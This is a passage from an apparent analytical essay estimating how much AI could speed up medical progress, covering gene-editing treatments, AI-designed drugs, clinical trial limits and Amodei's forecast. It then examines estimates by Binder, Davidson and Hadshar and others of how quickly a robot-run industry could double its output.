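This would save years on the second and later treatments in a family but little time on the first. Musunuru points out that a shorter path with a single trial seems to require late-stage manufacturing and safety standards from the start, which university teams can rarely meet alone. EveryONE Medicines, a company that wanted to make bespoke treatments, announced in March that it would close, and an anonymous source blamed the February draft for still requiring a separate application for each drug. The October proposal may resolve that problem, but only for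 edits that all have the same intended result.

The liver is also the easiest organ to treat this way, because it collects fat particles from the blood. An AI system could design an edit for a brain disease in an afternoon, but doctors would still need a way to get it into enough brain cells.

### A medicine that AI helped to design

Rentosertib is a better test of what AI does for ordinary medicines. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, used one AI system to pick a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and another to design rentosertib, which blocks the protein. The company says that going from the search for a target to a candidate ready for formal safety tests took about 18 months, ending in early 2021, and cost roughly $2.6 million.

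The first human trials followed within about a year. A later 12-week trial compared three dosing schedules with a placebo in 71 patients. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that patients on the highest single dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but only 18 people took that dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

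The company announced these results in November 2024. The first patient in the final trial took a dose 22 months later, in September 2026, a gap longer than the entire AI-assisted discovery stage. The company plans to enroll 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Zuojun Xu, the lead investigator, expects approval three to four years after the start of this phase "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

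If Xu is right, approval will come in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the search for a target began. AI saved about three years of design work compared with Paul's figures, and probably some of the earlier search. The gain is useful to patients, who typically live only a few years after diagnosis, but it is far less than a tenfold speed-up.

Drugs discovered with AI can still fail in patients. In May 2025 Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its most advanced candidate, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, because longer-term data didn't confirm the early signs of benefit.

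### Reading, writing and designing genomes

Genome projects avoid patients entirely, so they show how fast biology can go when most of the work is technical.

| Project | Goal | Length in DNA letters | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Read a human genome | 3.1 billion | 1990–2003 | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars |
| Synthetic yeast genome | Rewrite all 16 yeast chromosomes | 12 million | Mid-2000s to January 2025 for the last chromosome | No single total |
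| Synthetic Human Genome project | Develop tools to write human DNA | 3.1 billion in the end | Five years from June 2025 | £10 million to start |
| AI-designed phages | Design a virus that infects bacteria | About 5,400 | Published September 2025 | A university-scale project |

The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year plan, but it left gaps of about 8% of the genome, which other researchers filled only in 2022. Better machines then made sequencing much cheaper. The cost of sequencing one human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, according to *Levers for Biological Progress* by the science writer Niko McCarty.

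Writing DNA has not become as cheap. McCarty puts the price at about $0.10 per letter, down from $20 in 2000, but it has not fallen since 2020. At that price, the DNA for a yeast genome costs about $1.2 million and for a human genome about $310 million, not including the cost of assembling the pieces.

The yeast took well over a decade because of slow laboratory work, not the cost of DNA. More than 200 researchers on several continents divided up the chromosomes and rearranged the DNA as they went. Some of their changes made the cells grow badly, so they had to find each fault, fix it and grow the cells again. A team led from Macquarie University in Sydney reported the final chromosome in January 2025, but researchers still had to combine all the chromosomes in one healthy cell. AI that predicted which changes would cause harm could have saved much of this time.

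Wellcome, a British charity, is funding the project to synthesize a human genome. Jason Chin leads it, and his group had earlier synthesized the whole genome of a bacterium. The researchers hope to complete one human chromosome in five to ten years and expect a whole genome to take decades. They intend to work with cells in the laboratory, not to create people.

In the phage project, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genomes to propose new versions of a small, well-studied virus that infects only bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The researchers tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. A success rate of about 5% is good enough when each test takes days and costs little. But a human genome is more than half a million times longer, and researchers could not test hundreds of designs on people to find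 the few that produced a healthy person.

### Waiting for the next generation

An inherited change spreads only as fast as the organism breeds. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that copies itself into the matching chromosome, so nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it, rather than the usual half. Researchers hope to use gene drives to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria or to remove invasive animals from islands.

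Suppose a drive copies itself perfectly, does its carriers no harm and starts at 1% of the gene copies in a mosquito population that mates at random. Let q be the share of copies without the drive. An ordinary copy can reach the next generation only through a mosquito with two ordinary copies, and such mosquitoes make up q² of the population. Therefore

share without the drive after n generations = 0.99^(2^n)

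The drive reaches 28% after five generations, 72% after seven and 99.4% after nine. With a new generation every month, nine generations take nine months. In people, whose generations last about 27 years, they would take 243 years.

Nobody proposes a gene drive in people, and an ordinary inherited edit would spread even more slowly. If it gave its carriers no advantage, it would on average not become more common. Even if each copy gave its carriers 10% more children, which is a huge advantage, the edit's share would take about 96 generations, or 2,600 years, to rise from 1% to 99%. Parents could spread it faster by choosing it for their children, but even if every baby born from tomorrow carried the edit, more than 30 years would pass before half the world's people had it. Doctors who want to help people already alive therefore edit cells in the patient's body, as KJ's doctors did, and the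 patient's children do not inherit the change.

The nine-month figure for mosquitoes is a minimum. In 2018 a group at Imperial College London wiped out caged mosquito populations with a gene drive that makes females sterile. It took 7 to 11 generations, close to the predicted number. In the wild, a drive would also have to spread between villages and survive dry seasons, and mutations could block it.

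Trees take much longer to change. Around 1990, researchers in New York State began trying to engineer an American chestnut that survives blight, and in 2020 they asked the US government to approve one. Three years later, scientists discovered that the trees in the trials came from a different engineered line from the one the researchers had described. Genetic testing could have caught this error at any time, and an AI system that checked every sample might well have done so, but the correct trees would still have needed years to grow.

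### Diseases that take years to appear

Preventing dementia may require treating people 15 years before they would fall ill. Even a very large trial would have to run for 15 years to measure a drug's effects that long after treatment starts.

Researchers avoid some of this wait with a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Regulators approved the first vaccine against human papillomavirus in 2006 because it prevented the abnormal growths that precede cervical cancer. Strong evidence that it prevented the cancer itself came in 2020, 14 years after approval, from records of about 1.7 million Swedish girls and women.

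Gene editing suits this approach when the missing protein is easy to measure in the blood. Beam Therapeutics is developing an edit for alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, in which the lungs lack a protective protein. Fierce Biotech's *Touching base* reports that the FDA agreed a year of blood measurements could support an early approval, with a further trial to follow. Analysts had thought the agency might require evidence of better lung function, which would have delayed the launch into 2030.

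A surrogate can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats predicted death. A 1989 trial showed that patients on the drugs died more often than those on placebo. Ageing research has the same problem. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six different "clocks" calculated from body measurements, but nobody knows whether lowering biological age on such a clock makes people live longer.

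### Consent

KJ's parents could weigh the new treatment against a liver transplant and decide, but a village can't consent to gene-drive mosquitoes in the same way, because the mosquitoes would also bite people who voted against releasing them. Target Malaria, a research group that hopes to use gene drives in Africa, spent years talking to communities in Burkina Faso. It had released only modified mosquitoes without a gene drive when the government halted its work there in August 2025. Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild.

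AI could translate documents and answer residents' questions at any hour. It could also make people more suspicious if they felt a machine was trying to persuade them. If an edit in people is inherited, no one can ask the descendants who would live with it.

### Amodei's forecast

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress in the 5 to 10 years after it first exists. He called this the "compressed 21st century". He imagined millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can design experiments and direct robots or people to carry them out.

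He named five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He thought the first three mattered most in biology, and that human constraints came in at clinical trials.

Amodei argued that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and he took this as a sign that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He also thought many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, for 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes. Because most such discoveries don't depend on one another, he argued, a large number of very able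 researchers could pursue them at once. He concluded that AI could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold, but he was sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

The CRISPR example supports him less than it seems to, because part of the delay came from missing data. Biologists recognised what CRISPR was for in 2005, when they found that its sequences matched the DNA of viruses. Even brilliant people could not have found that match in 1990, because too few viruses had been sequenced.

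### What biologists and drug developers object to

McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but thinks many bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide about once a day. Biologists often have to try a plant gene in a bacterium to find out whether it will work there. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the newborns died and the rest seemed normal.

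Robots don't automatically fix this. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. His laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To find the leak, a robot would have had to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

Amodei answers that he means a virtual biologist who also invents better experiments, not just the data-analysis tool that critics picture. McCarty's own suggestions show how better experiments might help. A bacterium from a salt marsh doubles every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as the usual laboratory species, and a way to copy DNA without living cells would save a day or two per experiment. Gains like these could multiply across a field. But McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better data before AI can reach its potential in cell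 biology, while Amodei expects the AI to supply them.

Drug developers worry that discovery was never the main problem. Jack Scannell, an analyst of drug research, and his colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new medicines per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over those decades, chemists learned to make and screen molecules thousands of times faster. Scannell later argued that the quality of early tests matters more than the number of molecules screened. If a test in cells or mice is a poor predictor of what happens in people, screening more molecules mostly finds more that pass the test but don't work in people.

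The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe has argued for years that choosing drug candidates faster saves little, because most fail in human trials when they turn out not to work or not to be safe. On Paul's figures, of the candidates that enter each phase of trials, 54% pass the first, 34% the second and 70% the third. Regulators approve 91% of those that remain.

### How far the replies go

The best reply for Amodei is that better medicines need smaller trials. He attributes much of the slowness to drugs that barely work, and the statistics support him. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect,

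people per group ≈ 16 × (spread between patients ÷ size of effect)²

where the spread is the standard deviation of the outcome. If a drug shifts the outcome by a fifth of the spread, the trial needs about 400 people in each group. Double the effect and 100 are enough.

Safety testing doesn't shrink in the same way. However well a drug works, a trial must treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Regulators accept smaller trials for very serious diseases and monitor patients afterwards, but this would be harder to justify for a pill meant for healthy 40-year-olds. For gene therapies, regulators can require 15 years of follow-up, according to BioSpace's *FDA's New Cell and Gene Therapy Guidances Finally Go a 'Click Further'*.

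Trials can also run in parallel. *FDA Touts Continued Commitment To Cell And Gene Therapy Products* (DiSabatino, 2025) lists designs that the FDA has encouraged for small groups of patients, including master protocols, which test several treatments under one plan, and adaptive trials, which researchers can change as results arrive. These designs save a good deal of setup and waiting, but they don't let a team learn from one drug's failure in people before it designs the next.

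The forecast therefore depends mainly on how long a single round takes. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could go from start to finish in about a year. He cites the Covid-19 vaccines, which took nine months and in his view should have taken about two. At one year each, ten successive rounds fit in a decade. But the vaccines built on years of preparation and were tested while the virus was infecting thousands of people a day. Approving them after two months would have meant relying on antibody levels before anyone knew what level protected people.

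Suppose instead that AI cuts design to a year and animal tests to six months, that strong effects and surrogate endpoints cut human trials to three years, and that approval takes six months. Each round then takes five years, less than half of Paul's figure, so a decade allows two rounds. A century of laboratory discoveries might still be possible in ten years, but a century of improvement in what doctors can offer looks much less likely, except for diseases like KJ's, where the cause is known and a blood test soon shows whether the treatment worked.

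### The laboratories and volunteers it would need

The FDA has approved roughly 50 new medicines a year recently. Ten times the usual rate of progress, measured crudely by that count, would mean 500 a year. With Paul's success rates and assumed sizes for each trial, one approval requires about 4,500 volunteers:

| Phase | Candidates tested per approval | People per trial (assumed) | People per approval |
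|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.6 | 50 | 430 |
| Second | 4.6 | 200 | 920 |
| Third | 1.6 | 2,000 | 3,140 |

Five hundred approvals a year would therefore require about 2.2 million new volunteers a year, compared with about 220,000 today. The total over the five to ten years of the forecast would be 11 to 22 million. If better candidates doubled the success rate in the second phase and halved the size of the third, about 1.1 million volunteers would be needed each year.

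The trials would be affordable. A study of trials that led to approvals between 2015 and 2016 found a median cost of about $41,000 per patient. At that price, 2.2 million volunteers would cost about $90 billion a year, or 0.3% of American GDP, a smaller share than the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

Laboratory capacity would also have to grow. McCarty counts more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States. If progress ten times as fast needed ten times as many experiments, the country would need the laboratory space, equipment and labour of five million scientists. If AI made half of the experiments unnecessary, the figure would be 2.5 million. Robots could do much of the work, but someone would have to build the robots and the laboratories in the first years of the decade, when the experiments would also have to start.

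Finding the right patients would probably be harder than paying for them. The plan for rentosertib's final trial is to recruit 320 people at 47 hospitals, or about seven at each. At that rate, recruiting 2.2 million volunteers a year would require over 300,000 separate arrangements with hospitals, each with staff to train and patients to monitor. For rare diseases, there may not be enough patients. CPS1 deficiency affects about one newborn in 1.3 million, or roughly 100 a year worldwide. A 320-person trial would take more than three years to fill even if every one of them enrolled, and trials of two rival treatments would have to split those patients between them.

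## How fast an automated industry could expand

People build and run almost every factory, mine and power station, so industry can't grow much faster than its workforce unless each worker produces more. Robots that could do all of this work, including building more robots, would remove that limit. Estimates of how long such an industry would take to double in size range from a few days to a few years.

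### Robot production before robots build robots

In 2025 manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, Denain and Rivière estimate. Other types are far more common:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

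If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. But Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide, since companies already use them for inspection and security.

Demand for robots that could do most manual work would be enormous. To see how manufacturers might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at wars, when demand for complicated goods also jumped. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year.

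| Product | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 |

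In the cases judged most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar shock today, four-legged robots would double every five to eight months, and robot arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. Growth might be slower than this because robot companies can't order car factories to switch products, as wartime governments could when they needed tanks. It might also be faster, because a robot that replaced a worker cheaply would be worth more to buyers than anything in the table.

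Gearboxes are the tightest limit on humanoids. An electric motor spins fast but weakly, so each major joint needs a precise gearbox to turn speed into force. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six gearboxes of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first and 2 million of the second each year, so either type would limit production to

3 million ÷ 6 = 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

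even if no other industry bought any. Robots with dexterous hands might need three times as many gearboxes, or more. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison. Gearbox factories don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

They then suppose that demand rises sharply at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

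A robot that works around the clock can replace about four full-time workers. Building ten million robots a year would therefore add the labor of 40 million people each year, or about 1% of the world's workforce. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out what happens when the robots start to build factories and parts themselves.

### Binder's calculation

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can already do any work people can do, at a competitive cost, and that robots under its control do the physical part. He then asks how fast the machines could multiply using the production methods of 2017.

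Binder's data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American government surveys businesses every five years to compile them, and the 2017 tables cover 402 industries. His detailed calculations use the 398 whose products the tables also track separately. He added official figures on the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

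The method is easiest to follow in an economy that makes a single good, which serves as both material and machinery. Suppose that producing one unit a year uses up 0.5 units of material and requires 0.6 units of machinery, a tenth of which wears out each year. If the economy grows at a rate g and nobody consumes anything, output has to cover the material, the replacements and the new machinery:

1 = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + g × 0.6

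g = 0.5 ÷ 0.6 − 0.1 ≈ 0.73

At 73% a year, compounding continuously, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.73 years, or about 11 months.

If people consume half of what remains after materials, 0.25 units are left for machinery. The growth rate falls to 0.25 ÷ 0.6 − 0.1, or 32%, and doubling takes 26 months. The rate falls by more than half because the economy still has to replace worn-out machines before it can add any.

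Delays also slow growth. If machinery takes half a year to install, the economy has to make it half a year early, when output is smaller. The equation becomes

1 = 0.5 + (0.1 + g) × 0.6 × e^(0.5g)

which gives a growth rate of 54% and a doubling time of between 15 and 16 months.

A model with hundreds of industries has one such equation for each product. Binder looks for the mix of industries that makes every product grow at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that von Neumann's model fixes the recipe for each product and varies only the scale of production.

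### How fast the machines could double

Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the restrictions one by one. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. "Emergency" means factories run day and night but still stop for maintenance, and "non-stop" is a theoretical maximum.

| Restrictions included | Today's hours | Emergency | Non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
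| Labour costs nothing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Plus construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Binder reckons that the average delay is about half the construction time, because builders use materials throughout a project, so six months corresponds to a one-year build. If the average delay for buildings were two years, the emergency growth rate would fall from 79% to 49%, even without the other restrictions. The table bases consumption on a standard economic model of how much people save. In his shorter article, Binder instead assumes that people consume half of all output, and gets a doubling time of 20 months.

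In Binder's detailed results, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time at emergency hours from about 11 months to 18. This seems to conflict with his statement that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Even so, growth would be far faster than in the American economy, which now takes decades to double.

Results for other rich countries are similar, so the answer isn't peculiar to American industry. In 1945 the method's inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. But he was projecting an economy much like the one he had measured. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output instead of 1%, and primary metals make up nearly 7% instead of 0.6%. The 2017 tables provide no direct evidence that industries could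 expand that much without running into shortages that the tables don't record.

Advanced chips may be one such shortage. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that chip factories are complex and slow to build, and might hold back everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that ordinary chips would be easier to make in quantity. He had not studied the question in detail, and conceded that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips within a larger industry.

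His estimate of the number of chips is at least consistent with other work. He assumes that an eight-chip server can replace about 130 workers, which works out to 0.06 chips per worker, close to the 0.07 implied by the estimate of OpenAI's digital workers. But the underlying comparison with the human brain is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

### The slow start

Today's economy could not grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to shift from today's mix of industries to one that could grow this fast, without letting anyone's consumption fall. He uses electricity and other utilities to measure progress, since every industry needs them and they are slow to expand.

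If people work emergency hours, construction delays average half a year and the economy invests half of its output, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. If delays average one year and the economy invests only 30% of its output, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. These times are counted from when AI can already do all the work, so they leave out the years before that and any hesitation by investors.

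Dismantling shops and offices for their parts would save a few months at most. People still use most of these buildings, and even unused buildings, such as spare houses, would be of little use for making equipment like turbines.

Extra investment also speeds up growth much less than proportionally. In a simpler model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate robot-run industry, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP a year, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. Investing 130 times as much saves only seven years because most of the growth comes from machines that the industry builds for itself.

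Binder's model has more than 20 million robots in use by about the fourth year. This is roughly in line with the 5 to 10 million robots a year that Denain and Rivière thought factories could plausibly produce, although they assumed that people would run the factories. They did not try to model the rest of industry, so this comparison covers only robots.

### Faster methods

Factories now use expensive machinery to save on labour. If labour became almost free, some older methods would make sense again. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery per ton. Robots could staff the older mill cheaply, and because it needs less machinery, it would cover the cost of its own replacement sooner.

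Binder tries several such changes. Robot factories wouldn't need offices or payroll departments, and machines wouldn't have to last 30 years in an economy that doubles every year. Together with older methods, these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. He is most confident about removing things that exist only for human workers, and much less sure how cheap and short-lived machines can be.

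At these speeds, construction delays matter more than efficiency. Suppose that machines could reproduce at 200% a year if new ones started work immediately, but that each takes six months to install. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

g = 2 × e^(−0.5g)

and comes to 113%, a doubling every seven months. Machines that were twice as productive would raise it only to about 170%, a doubling every five months. Without the delay, they would double every two.

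### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) divides the expansion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then runs factories staffed by robots, and finally controls nanotechnology. The third stage depends on machines that may not be feasible.

During the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones while an AI system advised them and reorganised the factory around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and companies about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as office workers who had lost their jobs to AI took up manual work. Multiplying these estimates gives a 12-fold increase, which they round to tenfold. Their forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this increase could happen within a few years.

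This estimate looks high. The best companies often have the best workers, so multiplying the two gains may count some of the same advantage twice. Twice as many workers would also need more machines and materials. Binder cites official American data showing that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more than the average from the same inputs. He assumes that better management could remove only about a third of the differences between factories.

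For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first compares the value that American manufacturing adds each year with the value of its buildings and equipment. They cite the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles national accounts, for figures of $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion in 2022. These should almost certainly be trillions. Binder's total for the private productive capital of the whole economy, based on data from the same agency, is about $27 trillion, and manufacturing must own far more than 0.02% of that. The mistake doesn't affect the result:

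5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because AI could run the factories better. But the ratio leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, which would also have to expand. Binder's method includes them, so it is better evidence for a doubling time of about a year.

The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. MacAskill and Moorhouse get a similar answer from similar figures. Binder gets six weeks, mostly because he assumes a price of $30,000.

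But a robot's payback time understates how long robots would take to double, because today's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the maker spreads over many years. If robots doubled every few months, companies would need new factories just as often and could not spread the cost. Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years for this reason, then lower it to about one year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers. The calculation also values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became abundant.

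Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate a doubling time "on the order of a year", although their appendix concludes with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand was strong.

### From years to days

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as robots become cheaper to make. Costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience, a pattern called a learning curve. They collected estimates of how many times production must double before the cost halves:

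| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Farming | 2–10 |

They assume that if robots cost half as much to make, a given number of robots can build new ones twice as fast. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The total gets ever closer to

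3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

so the model predicts an unlimited number of robots within six years. Something must stop the process before then.

Davidson and Hadshar assume that energy is the limit. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times the number built by the time they wrote. Expanding that far would cut the doubling time to a few hours on their middle estimate of the learning curve, and to less than a second on their fastest. They don't take these figures literally, and use animals to set a more believable limit.

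Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Some bacteria take only hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings.

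Flies show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they start with food that other organisms have made. To expand at the same pace, an automated industry would also have to smelt metal, etch chips and build roads.

Davidson and Hadshar's calculation also starts from the number of humanoid robots, which is misleadingly small. Humanoids could multiply a billionfold because almost none exist yet, but the rest of industry is already large. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth is about 10,000 terawatts. If energy use grows in step with industry, industry could double only about nine times before reaching that level. With costs halving every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six weeks, which is about how long a rat population takes to double. Shortening it to a few days would require faster learning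 or much less energy per unit of output.

A learning curve also measures cost, which may fall without the work getting any quicker. Cheaper concrete still has to harden.

### If AI cannot do all the work

Everything after Denain and Rivière's estimates assumes that AI and robots can replace nearly all human labour. Binder accepts this, and argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

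The economists Jones and Tonetti expect AI to speed up growth only gradually. In their model, output is 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. They attribute the slow pace to "weak links", tasks that people still do and that hold back everything else, much as in Amdahl's law.

Jones and Tonetti warn that these numbers are very preliminary and may change. They used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation would advance, and they call this the weakest part of their work. Their historical results could also support faster growth. They calculate that if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth by 2023. If AI took over new tasks much faster than earlier machines did, productivity might rise much faster too.

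Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would not stop growth for long, because workers from all the other jobs could move into them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before it ran short of workers, but it could grow only fivefold if they had to do one task in five. The argument also depends on former drivers and accountants being able to learn the remaining work, which might be hard if that work is repairing chipmaking machines. Binder expects AI to master the last tasks before workers run short, but he gives no evidence for the timing.

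*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that nobody should be highly confident either way. Regulation and physical bottlenecks are among the questions it leaves open.

### Minerals, energy and heat

Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth very little. Copper is the main concern. The ore miners dig was about 2% copper a century ago and is about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use ore of about 0.15% and would need roughly three times as much mining equipment per ton of metal. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium is plentiful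 in the Earth's crust and could replace copper in most wiring and motors, though they would have to be somewhat larger.

Oil would run short much sooner. Binder calculates that building enough machinery for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar power and batteries would cut his emergency growth rate from 79% to 45%, and switching to nuclear power would cut it to 50%. The solar figure is too optimistic because it allows for only four hours of storage. Binder has since agreed with a reader that this isn't enough.

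In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares how long each kind of power supply takes to produce enough energy to replace itself. Today's large solar farms take about 1.6 years, counting everything that goes into making them. An economy that depends on them can't grow faster than the inverse of that time, about 64% a year. Better solar power could grow much faster.

Much of the material in a solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder sketches a thin panel designed to last one year. With batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the system would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about 10 days. Accounting for factories and delays, he calculates that it could double every 16 days. The design is untested and relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. The estimate covers only the power supply. Binder thinks robots,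 vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains, might take longer to double.

Waste heat would become a problem within a few more doublings if the energy came from nuclear fuel, since almost all of that energy ends up warming the planet. Six doublings would take world energy use from 20 terawatts to nearly 1,300, and the heat released would warm the Earth about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Solar panels would add less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

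### Regulation and demand

Governments could forbid much of this expansion. Binder expects rules to slow it but not stop it, because a country that allowed robots would soon outproduce those that didn't. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times the output of its rivals, and therefore four times the capacity to make weapons.

But a permissive country would still need advanced chips and precise gearboxes to begin. Few countries make them, and those that do can refuse to sell them, as the United States already does with its best chips. An agreement among a handful of suppliers might therefore delay the rest of the world for years. It would do little to restrain the suppliers, which are also the countries best placed to build an automated industry.

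Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all the goods, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Others replied that governments might use the output for an arms race or to remake the world to suit an ideology. Binder also sees plenty of ordinary demand, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even before people start to want things now too expensive to consider.

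On Binder's estimates, an automated industry could reach ten times today's output, a little over three doublings, within about a decade, provided that the machines' owners chose to make goods for everyone else or that everyone else had the income to buy them.
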